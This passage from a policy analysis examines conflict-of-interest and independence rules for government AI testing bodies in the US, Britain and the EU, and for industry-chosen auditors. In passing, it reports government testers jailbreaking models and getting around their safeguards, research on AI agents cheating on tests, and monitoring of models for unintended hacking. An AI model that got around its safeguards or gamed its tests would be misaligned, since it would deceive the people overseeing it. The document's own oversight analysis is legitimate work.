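The original consortium was probably more exposed under FACA. In the 2023 notice, NIST said it wanted to use the consortium's resources to meet the requirements of Biden's order, and several of the nine tasks were to develop guidance, so members might have been helping the agency write its own guidance. Sending drafts to private standards bodies makes FACA less likely to apply, whether or not NIST's lawyers intended this.

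### The FDA's safeguards without a license at stake

Several of the FDA's rules for consortia depend on the convener being separate from the agency. An FDA liaison must stay out of managing a consortium, but NIST's staff cannot, because NIST runs its own. Since NIST is the convener, it has no outside convener to discipline if it breaks its promise of openness. A member that objects can leave but may not be free to explain why.

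NIST's published terms for the consortium also don't provide for a public file like the one the FDA's older regulation on standards requires. NIST does invite public comments on its own draft reports and sometimes asks the public for information before writing them. Outsiders can object to these drafts, but they may never learn which alternatives the consortium's members rejected or who opposed those alternatives.

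The FDA's limits on what liaisons may say about applications and its rule on recusal from reviews matter less at NIST, which has no applications to review. A NIST scientist can tell a developer that its test for dangerous capabilities is poor without prejudging a decision on whether the developer may sell its model. For the same reason, a private meeting with NIST is worth less to a company than one with the FDA official who will review its drug.

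The choice of a test can still be worth a lot of money. A proposed test might make one developer's models look much safer from hackers than its rivals'. If NIST puts that test in a draft and a standards body adopts it, customers and insurers may rely on it for years. A NIST employee who hopes to work for that developer, or who helped invent the test, should stay out of the decision even where Section 208 doesn't require it.

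The US AI center, which is also part of NIST, tests models under separate agreements with individual companies, so a problem closer to the FDA's could arise. An employee might spend a year designing a test with a developer's scientists in a task group and then use it to evaluate that developer's model. Under the FDA's rule on standards, an employee who helped write a standard may not sign the agency's decision on it. NIST could adapt that rule by having someone who did not help design the test sign the evaluation.

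## The US AI center's testing agreements and the White House accord

The US AI center, the part of NIST that tests models, works with companies under separate agreements. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls each one a memorandum of understanding, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

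### What the center gets and what it publishes

Slides from March 2026 by NIST (2026) list the main terms of the memoranda. The center gets privileged access to models before and after release, and it shares its results with the developer in confidence. The developer also waives its terms of service so that the center's staff can "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its safety rules. An ordinary customer who did this would usually break the contract.

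Developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These versions show what a model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to be done on classified systems.

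NIST's slides list the memoranda separately from its CRADAs, the joint research contracts behind its AI consortium. The CRADA statute sets rules on inventions, confidentiality and staff conduct, while the two sides mostly decide the terms of a memorandum themselves. The May announcement describes the new agreements but doesn't reproduce them, so readers can't tell from it whether a company may block publication of a bad result or how long the results stay confidential.

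The center has published some of its work, including reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek and research on how AI agents cheat on tests. In its AI Action Plan, the administration tells the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate." The center may therefore publish a report on a Chinese company that never agreed to a test while keeping its report on a cooperating American company private. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and companies might not hand over unreleased models if the results weren't confidential. But the center could publish a short summary of each evaluation without revealing exploitable details or companies' confidential information.

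The center also takes part in the administration's newer voluntary framework for testing models before release, which may put it under more time pressure. The blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a testing window of up to 30 days before release, with confidentiality and security requirements to protect the companies. A developer could repair a safeguard in that time but would rarely want to retrain a model, so a serious finding would arrive when the company had the most to lose from a delay.

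### Advising a developer and judging its model

A liaison from the FDA's drug center may not discuss a particular company's application with a consortium. Under the AI center's agreements, by contrast, staff work with individual companies on their products. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements," and the center shares its results partly so that developers can strengthen their safeguards.

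Suppose an evaluator spends March helping a developer stop its model from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. In June she tests the next version and finds that the fix doesn't work. Her report would criticize her own advice as well as the company's model. Under the FDA's approach to consortia, her managers would at least have to consider giving the June test to someone else. NIST's published descriptions of the agreements include no such requirement.

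The comparison is a little unfair to the AI center, because the FDA also advises individual drug companies on their trials and then judges the results, often with the same reviewers. It separates advising from judging mainly when its staff work with consortia. In an ordinary drug review, the final decision is what protects the public. The company can't sell the drug without approval, an official has to sign the decision, and the FDA publishes its scientific reviews of the new drugs it approves.

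An AI evaluation leads to no such decision, so a lenient evaluator can't license a dangerous model. But the developer can still tell customers that the government tested the model, and they may have no way to learn how it did. By the FDA's standards, the agreements lack both a separate reviewer and a signed public conclusion, and the lack of a conclusion therefore matters more. If the center published one and named the staff who had advised the developer, outsiders could judge whether the advice had compromised the test. Splitting the staff into two teams might be too expensive for an organization with a budget of $10 million a year.

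### Staff who come from AI companies, or leave for them

People who can test an advanced model have often worked for a company that builds one. The ordinary ethics rules for federal employees apply to them, sometimes awkwardly.

Shares are the clearest problem. The Office of Government Ethics has long exempted small holdings from Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law. The exemption covers up to $15,000 in a company that is a party to the matter, but only if the shares are publicly traded. A recruit who was paid partly in shares of an unlisted AI developer can't use it. She would have to sell the shares, which may be difficult, or stay out of work that affects the company. The center could also grant a waiver, but that would be hard to justify for shares worth $2 million.

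Even if she sold everything, the impartiality rule would still apply to her. For one year after leaving a company, a federal employee should not work on a matter in which that company is a party if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. An ethics official can still authorize the work if he or she decides that the government's need for her outweighs the concern. If the company gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 as she left for a government job, the period is normally two years from the date she received it.

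The impartiality rule works well for company testing, because an evaluation of one developer's model clearly involves a specific party. It is much less useful for general standards, which affect every developer without naming any. It also doesn't cover a former employer's competitors. A researcher who left Anthropic last month should stay out of tests of Anthropic's models, but the rule would let her test OpenAI's models immediately, even though she might be tempted to judge them harshly.

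The one-year period is short enough that it did not restrict Paul Christiano's work on OpenAI's models when the Commerce Department made him the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. He had run a research team at OpenAI but left the company in 2021. That was probably the right result, since three years is a long time in this field and the institute needed people who understood the models. The rules did not address concerns about his outlook rather than his finances.

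After leaving the government, an official may never represent a company to it on a specific matter that she worked on personally and substantially. For two years, she also may not do so on specific matters that were under her responsibility in her last year. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. These rules don't stop a former official from taking a job with a company she tested, or from advising it behind the scenes, as long as she doesn't reveal confidential information.

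Elizabeth Kelly led the institute when it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. She left the government in early 2025 and went to work for Anthropic. The law allowed this, but it would bar her from representing Anthropic to the government on the agreement if she took a substantial part in making it. There is no sign that she has represented the company in this way. Her move is evidence of how small the field is, but it doesn't show that she favored Anthropic while in office.

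The permanent ban may also lose its practical effect quickly, because the rules were designed for contracts and lawsuits that last for years. If a court treated each model's evaluation as a separate matter, an evaluator who had tested one version could join the developer and argue with the government about the next one a few months later.

### Reporting to the White House

Pressure on the center could come from the White House as well as from the companies. In October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men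 to help manage the center. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

The Associated Press added to this account on November 8 in an article carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Its statement cited the President's new AI task force and a report on risks that he had commissioned.

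Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, though the article doesn't report that anyone has changed a finding. Others argued that the center could gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the President. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

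But the center was in a weak position to resist pressure. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. In August, Congress had started asking why the center no longer published its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which was probably good advice but also meant that a company was lobbying for the agency that examined it.

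Conflict-of-interest law offers almost no protection here, because it deals with financial interests. An evaluator may soften a report because the White House wants good news about American AI, even if she owns no shares in a company and expects no job from one. She may fear losing her government job, but the regulations generally don't count a federal salary as a disqualifying interest. Section 208 doesn't apply to the President or Vice President.

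This gap exists for a good reason. Voters elect a president to direct the executive branch, and a rule that treated every White House instruction as a conflict would leave unelected officials accountable to no one. But private interests can also influence an agency through politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the President, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the White House treated OpenAI leniently out of gratitude, the staff who carried out its wishes would have no conflict of interest that the law recognizes. The donation doesn't show that this has happened.

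Different rules would help more. Congress could give the center's director a fixed term, though the President might still be able to fire him. It could also require the center to publish a summary of every evaluation by a set date, and to list in it any changes that officials outside the center had requested. The White House could still disagree with a finding, but it would have to do so in public.

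### The accord and the officials in charge of it

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which includes xAI) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the center, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and makes sure that problems get fixed.

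The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the accord says lawmakers might eventually write the measures into law.

The President put a task force of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first official meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers and promised to engage with developers.

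*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Cairncross run the working group that is to carry out the accord. Press accounts name no other members. If the reports about the center are right, Cairncross helps manage the government's testers while leading its dealings with the companies they test. An official who wants the accord to look like a success has a motive to dislike a bad test result. No ethics rule requires him to give up either job, because the conflict isn't financial.

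### Standards due by January 31

The accord set no dates, but the task force and all six companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out in detail. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

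The companies seem to be writing the standards. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" and does not mention a government drafter. The accord leaves it to the companies to meet and agree on good practice. NIST writes standards, but Stan's list of the officials at the December meeting includes nobody from its staff. Kratsios, who reportedly helps to manage the AI center, did attend.

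Self-written standards have some advantages, since the companies know their own systems and a government draft is unlikely to be ready in two months. But a "minimum" standard can require very little. A company could promise to monitor its models for unauthorized hacking and then check only a small sample of its records once a quarter. If six competitors agree on the standard together, the one with the weakest controls has a reason to insist on the lowest requirement, and Congress may later treat the result as the industry norm.

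### When the law on advisory committees would apply

The task force appears to consist only of officials, which would exempt it from FACA. Under *In re Cheney*, company executives can attend and argue without affecting the exemption, as long as they have no vote or veto. If the working group had agreed not to adopt any standard without the six companies' consent, that would look like a veto, and the exemption would be in doubt.

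FACA almost certainly doesn't apply to the companies' own regular meetings if the companies call them, choose who comes and write standards for themselves. It would be more likely to apply if Clayton's staff called the meetings, set the agenda and asked the companies to recommend rules for the government to adopt. The clause about future laws makes this more than a remote possibility, since officials could ask the group that wrote the industry code what Congress should enact, which would turn the code into advice.

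The December meeting mostly avoided the features of an advisory committee, because the companies were making promises about their own conduct. It came closer to advice when, according to The Jerusalem Post, the officials and companies together "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. Companies whose models had found weaknesses in encryption were helping to tell the public how serious the threat was. A single statement probably doesn't turn a meeting into an advisory committee, but a standing group that produced such assessments for the White House might be one.

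Clayton may also be able to exempt the task force, since the director of national intelligence can exempt his office's committees on national security grounds. A challenger could reply that the President, not Clayton's office, created the task force. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

Officials could avoid the question by meeting the companies separately, because FACA covers advice from a group. Suppose Cairncross telephoned six chief executives, asked each what the minimum standard should be and then chose a standard himself. Each executive would be giving an individual opinion, so there would be no committee. He could probably take the same draft from one company to the next until nobody objected. The result might be identical to a joint recommendation, but there would be no meeting for the public to attend and perhaps no minutes, so FACA gives officials a reason to consult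 an industry less openly.

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members. This board would be the clearest candidate for an advisory committee. FACA would almost certainly apply if he appointed executives and academics to advise him as a group, but not if all ten members were government officials. If he gave the board power to stop the release of a model, it would no longer be merely advisory, and it would need legal authority that a voluntary accord can't supply.

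### Auditors whom the companies choose and pay

Under the accord, each company will hire its own auditor. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to avoid a harsh report, and a company can look for a lenient auditor. This conflict of interest is more serious than the one user fees create, because drug companies can't choose who reviews them.

The companies are to hire auditors by December 31, a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. Unless a company sets its standards early, it will negotiate the contract before anyone knows what the audit should measure, and could agree to a narrow audit. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by January 31, when some of the standards may be only days old.

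Financial auditing has the same basic conflict, and American law has dealt with it in more detail since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. A listed company's independent directors must hire and oversee the auditor. The audit firm can't sell the company most kinds of consulting, and a separate regulator inspects the firm's work. The accord also has an independent board committee, which is useful if the committee chooses the auditor, but the published accounts describe the committee only as receiving the auditor's reports. They don't mention any limit on other business between the auditor and the company, or any inspection of the auditor's work.

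A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best reason to take this seriously. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues, who published the results in 2013, studied industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

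The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the pay. Smoke is also easier to measure twice than the risk that a model will escape its controls. Still, most of the scheme would carry over to AI. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the company being audited could assign the auditors. The AI center could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, since it already has access to several of the companies' models, though for now it would need each company's permission to publish the results.

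## Conflict-of-interest limits on AI bodies in Britain and the European Union

FACA and Section 208 apply only to American agencies and officials, so Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office work under other rules. The British institute tests advanced models but can't order a developer to do anything, while the AI Office enforces a law on the companies whose models it studies.

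### A British institute without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It describes itself as a directorate of the science department, so its staff work for that department rather than a separate public body. No act of Parliament sets out its powers or protects its independence. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that its role is to build evidence on the risks of AI to inform government decisions.

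Like the US AI center, the institute tests unreleased models only if developers agree. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Access resumed after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Nobody has shown that a company withheld a model to punish the institute for a harsh report, but the institute now knows that it can easily lose access.

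The institute also can't stop a release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. The member wanted Parliament to give the institute the power to delay a dangerous launch, which would make a lenient evaluator much more dangerous.

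### Rules for British officials

British civil servants must tell their department about any shares or business interests, held by them or their immediate family, that they could further through their official position. They must then follow the department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing those interests. These duties come from the Civil Service Management Code and form part of their terms of employment. Criminal law covers bribery and serious misconduct, but an official who failed to declare shares would normally be disciplined rather than prosecuted.

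Britain leaves more to managers' discretion than Section 208 does. A recruit with $2 million in unlisted shares of an AI developer would be hard to employ at the American center. In Britain, her managers could let her keep the shares and assign her to other companies' models. That makes it easier to hire people who understand the technology, but the public has to trust the managers.

Separate rules require senior officials to ask permission for new work for two years after they leave government, and more junior ones normally for one year, if the job is connected to what they did there. The department can impose a waiting period or restrict lobbying, but these rules are not criminal law either.

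Rishi Sunak, who launched the institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic in 2025. At the time, former ministers had to consult an independent committee about such appointments. Its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* acknowledges that he had announced the institute and made many decisions affecting AI companies. The committee could recommend conditions, such as a ban on lobbying, but it could not stop him from taking the job.

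Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Unlike the American one-year rule, the British rules don't appear to set a fixed period during which recruits should avoid work involving their former employers.

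The government does publish the interests of the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The science department's register mentions his wife's investments in companies "deemed not to be in scope" of the institute's work. It doesn't name the companies, so readers can't judge whether they are in scope.

The institute does not appear to have published a policy on its staff's ties to AI companies, or a list of which staff step aside from which tests. Sovereign AI, another British government unit, showed that more openness is possible by publishing *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), about a newly hired civil servant.

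Rules about looking for a new job don't help much with staff on loan, who usually expect to return to their employers. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty all placed employees in the science department. The article's examples concern the department, not the institute's testers.

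### A research chairman with a job at Anthropic

A 2026 case shows how Britain handles a serious conflict of interest. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious science, much of it involving AI. On July 31 officials learned that he planned to work for Anthropic. They applied the code of conduct for members of public boards and agreed in August that he could keep both roles. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later told Parliament that Clifford would have to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and keep ARIA's information from helping the company.

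Anthropic's hiring of Clifford became public on September 2. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford resigned on September 6 but stayed until November 6 to allow a handover. During that time ARIA was to make no new partnerships with Anthropic and was to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

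Onwurah asked the right question. Recusal works for an official whose conflict affects a few decisions a year, but the chairman of an agency that funds so much AI research would have had to recuse himself constantly. Section 208 would also have allowed recusal, but it would have made it a crime to take part in a decision in which he had a conflict. Outsiders would also have struggled to check that Clifford kept his promises, because Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act.

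### What the institute publishes

No law specifies which test results the institute must publish, or when. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models but does not name them. Narayan said the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the debate, according to Computer Weekly. The report shows how fast AI is improving, but a hospital can't use it to find the safer of two models.

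The institute is freer to discuss models that anyone can download, because it needs nobody's permission to test them. It has reported that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It has also published some evaluations of named models that companies supplied. But without a fixed rule, an outsider can't tell whether a missing report means the institute ran no test, found nothing or agreed not to publish.

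The institute is part of a department, so it has to answer freedom of information requests, but exemptions for confidential and commercially sensitive material could cover much of what developers provide. Members of Parliament have also found the institute hard to reach. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation until that week.

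The institute also has an advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. FACA would probably cover such a board in the United States, but Britain has no general law of this kind.

### Company money in the Alignment Project

The institute's Alignment Project funds outside research on how to make AI systems act as people intend. Companies contribute money and computing power to the project, so it resembles a drug consortium more than the institute's other work does.

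The fund began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from backers including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, ARIA, the Canadian government's AI institute and several charities. The AI Security Institute reported that another £12 million had brought the total to £27 million by the time the first 60 grants were ready. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. Microsoft also contributed, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* does not give the amount.

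Some of the help comes as computing, including credits worth up to £5 million offered by AWS, according to Security World Market's *AI Security Institute joins forces to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Anthropic as another source of computing, but the size of Anthropic's share does not appear to be public. A single grant can reach £1 million.

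The institute leads the project and announces the winners, so its staff presumably have the final say on grants. The project's public descriptions don't appear to explain what part the advisers or the funders play. According to Transformer, the advisory board at the launch included Bengio, the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI became a funder several months later. If the advisers help to pick projects, Kolter should stay out of decisions on work that could help or embarrass OpenAI, and the institute should publish that rule.

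When the FDA's partners take industry money, they must promise that funders will not influence the results, but no British statute requires the Alignment Project to do the same. The institute may have put such a promise in its contracts with funders, but if so, it has not publicized it much. The fund does name its backers.

Such a promise would not keep funders from influencing the choice of subject. Suppose the fund can afford only one of two projects, one to improve a method OpenAI uses to monitor its models and one to test whether that method fails. The institute's staff could tell which project OpenAI would prefer without being told, especially with another round of fundraising ahead.

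This money is less worrying than the drug user fees because it goes to outside researchers, not to the salaries of the institute's testers, and because OpenAI's gift equals only about 8 percent of the institute's £66 million annual budget. If OpenAI withdrew its gift, some scientists would lose grants, but the institute could still pay its staff. OpenAI would do more damage by withdrawing access to its models.

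### The EU's independent experts

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' obligations took effect in August 2025. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, they became enforceable in August 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in August 2027 for older ones.

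A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the office. The Commission announced its members on June 1, 2026, after an open call the previous summer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which is binding law, sets the rules on their independence.

During her two-year term, a member of the panel may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one if the contract could affect her independence. This condition is sensible, since without it the rule would prohibit even a paid chatbot subscription. But someone must then decide whether, for example, a university laboratory's research agreement with Google could affect a member's independence.

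The regulation lets members own shares, but they must declare any interest that people could reasonably think compromises them, including those of close relatives, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The secretariat publishes each declaration with the member's name and résumé. The Commission considers possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, and the AI Office may dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

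The ban on jobs applies only during an expert's term. She could leave an AI company the day before her appointment, though her declaration should reveal that job. Nothing in the regulation would prevent her from joining an AI company the day after her term ends, but her duty of confidentiality would limit what she could tell her new employer.

The panel publishes its opinions, except where that would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. If it holds a hearing with companies or other outsiders, the public can learn who took part and what the panel concluded. FACA would also require open meetings and a balance of views, whereas the European rules mainly balance nationality. Each EU country gets one to three experts if enough qualified people apply.

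Members can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but only if a majority of the panel agrees. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the case. A member who needs information from a developer must have the support of a third of the panel, and the office can still refuse to request it. The regulation provides pay for tasks that the office requests but not for preparing alerts that members start themselves. This gives members less incentive to prepare alerts, even though the panel is meant to spot what the office has missed.

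### EU staff and the AI envoy

The EU's Staff Regulations forbid AI Office officials to handle any matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, officials must tell the Commission about any new job, and the Commission can ban or restrict work that is related to their last three years in office and could conflict with the EU's interests. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reviewed the case of a manager who joined a multinational company after more than 20 years in the competition department. The Commission had restricted the manager's work on related cases, and the ombudsman found no fault with how it handled the risks.

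The Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its envoy for industrial AI has been more contentious. Campaigners say he sits on numerous company boards and owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. The EU Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment in September 2026, according to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. Snabe promotes the use of AI in industry and does not work for the AI Office, so the allegations are little evidence of conflicts of interest among enforcement staff.

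### Who wrote the code of practice

The AI Act gives developers broad duties, such as reducing serious risks, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to show compliance, so its drafters largely settled what the AI Office would later expect.

The office appointed 13 outside experts to lead four working groups, and the European Commission (2024) introduced the experts that September. They included Bengio, who led the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who led the group on governance. The office looked for independent experts with no financial interests in the outcome, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

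Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that build general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that these companies were the code's main addressees and attended the workshops in addition to the general meetings.

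In April 2025 two campaign groups published their objections in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. They counted 15 American companies among those invited to the workshops, nearly half the total. Other participants couldn't unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance, vote for the ones they liked and react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

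The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels," as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to accept because, by the Commission's own description, model developers had a channel that others lacked. A better defense would have been that the chairs needed to know what developers could do, and that a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it.

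The European Commission could have reduced the harm by letting everyone see what the companies said. In its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, it promised to share the workshop minutes with all participants. The campaigners' sources said they never arrived, and the reply that Kroet quotes doesn't mention them. Near the end, leading American companies also had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

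The strongest evidence that lobbying changed the code concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that developers should not have to examine the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination in every case. The third draft moved that risk to a list of risks for possible consideration. This shows that the two competitors coordinated and that the drafters gave them what they wanted, but it doesn't show why the drafters did so. The AI Act ties its special duties to risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities, and an independent expert could honestly doubt that discrimination is one of those risks. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the final code that July.

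The same campaigners objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organized meetings and summarized comments. This work is less influential than drafting, but it still offers chances to leave things out.

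Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners prepared a complaint to the ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera in June 2025. No decision on it appears to be public. The independence rules for the chairs would have been more convincing if the Commission had explained how it applied similar rules to the people preparing the chairs' papers.

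### Separating advice from enforcement

The EU's AI Office organized the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, then assessed the finished code together with a board of national representatives. It now enforces the law that the code interprets. The EU tried to create some distance between the office and the code by having independent chairs write it. But unlike the FDA's older rule on standards, the AI Act doesn't require the officials who approve a code to be different from those who helped draft it.

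The Commission's assessment was also broad. When a member of the European Parliament complained about possible discrepancies between the AI Act and the code, the Commission replied that it only had to judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more clarity, according to *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, officials do not have to defend each provision that the drafters weakened.

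The scientific panel has a more precise safeguard. If the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model, it must check whether that job would compromise the member's current work for the panel and, if so, give the panel work to someone else. But the regulation does not stop an expert who pushed for an alert about a model from later advising the Commission on how to respond.

The British institute has avoided most of this difficulty because it has no rules to enforce, but that could change. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Experts based in a laboratory would see far more than visitors do, but they would also have daily social contact with the people they were checking, which Kwak thinks is how officials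 come to share an industry's outlook. Burnham did not say who would employ the experts or how long they would stay.
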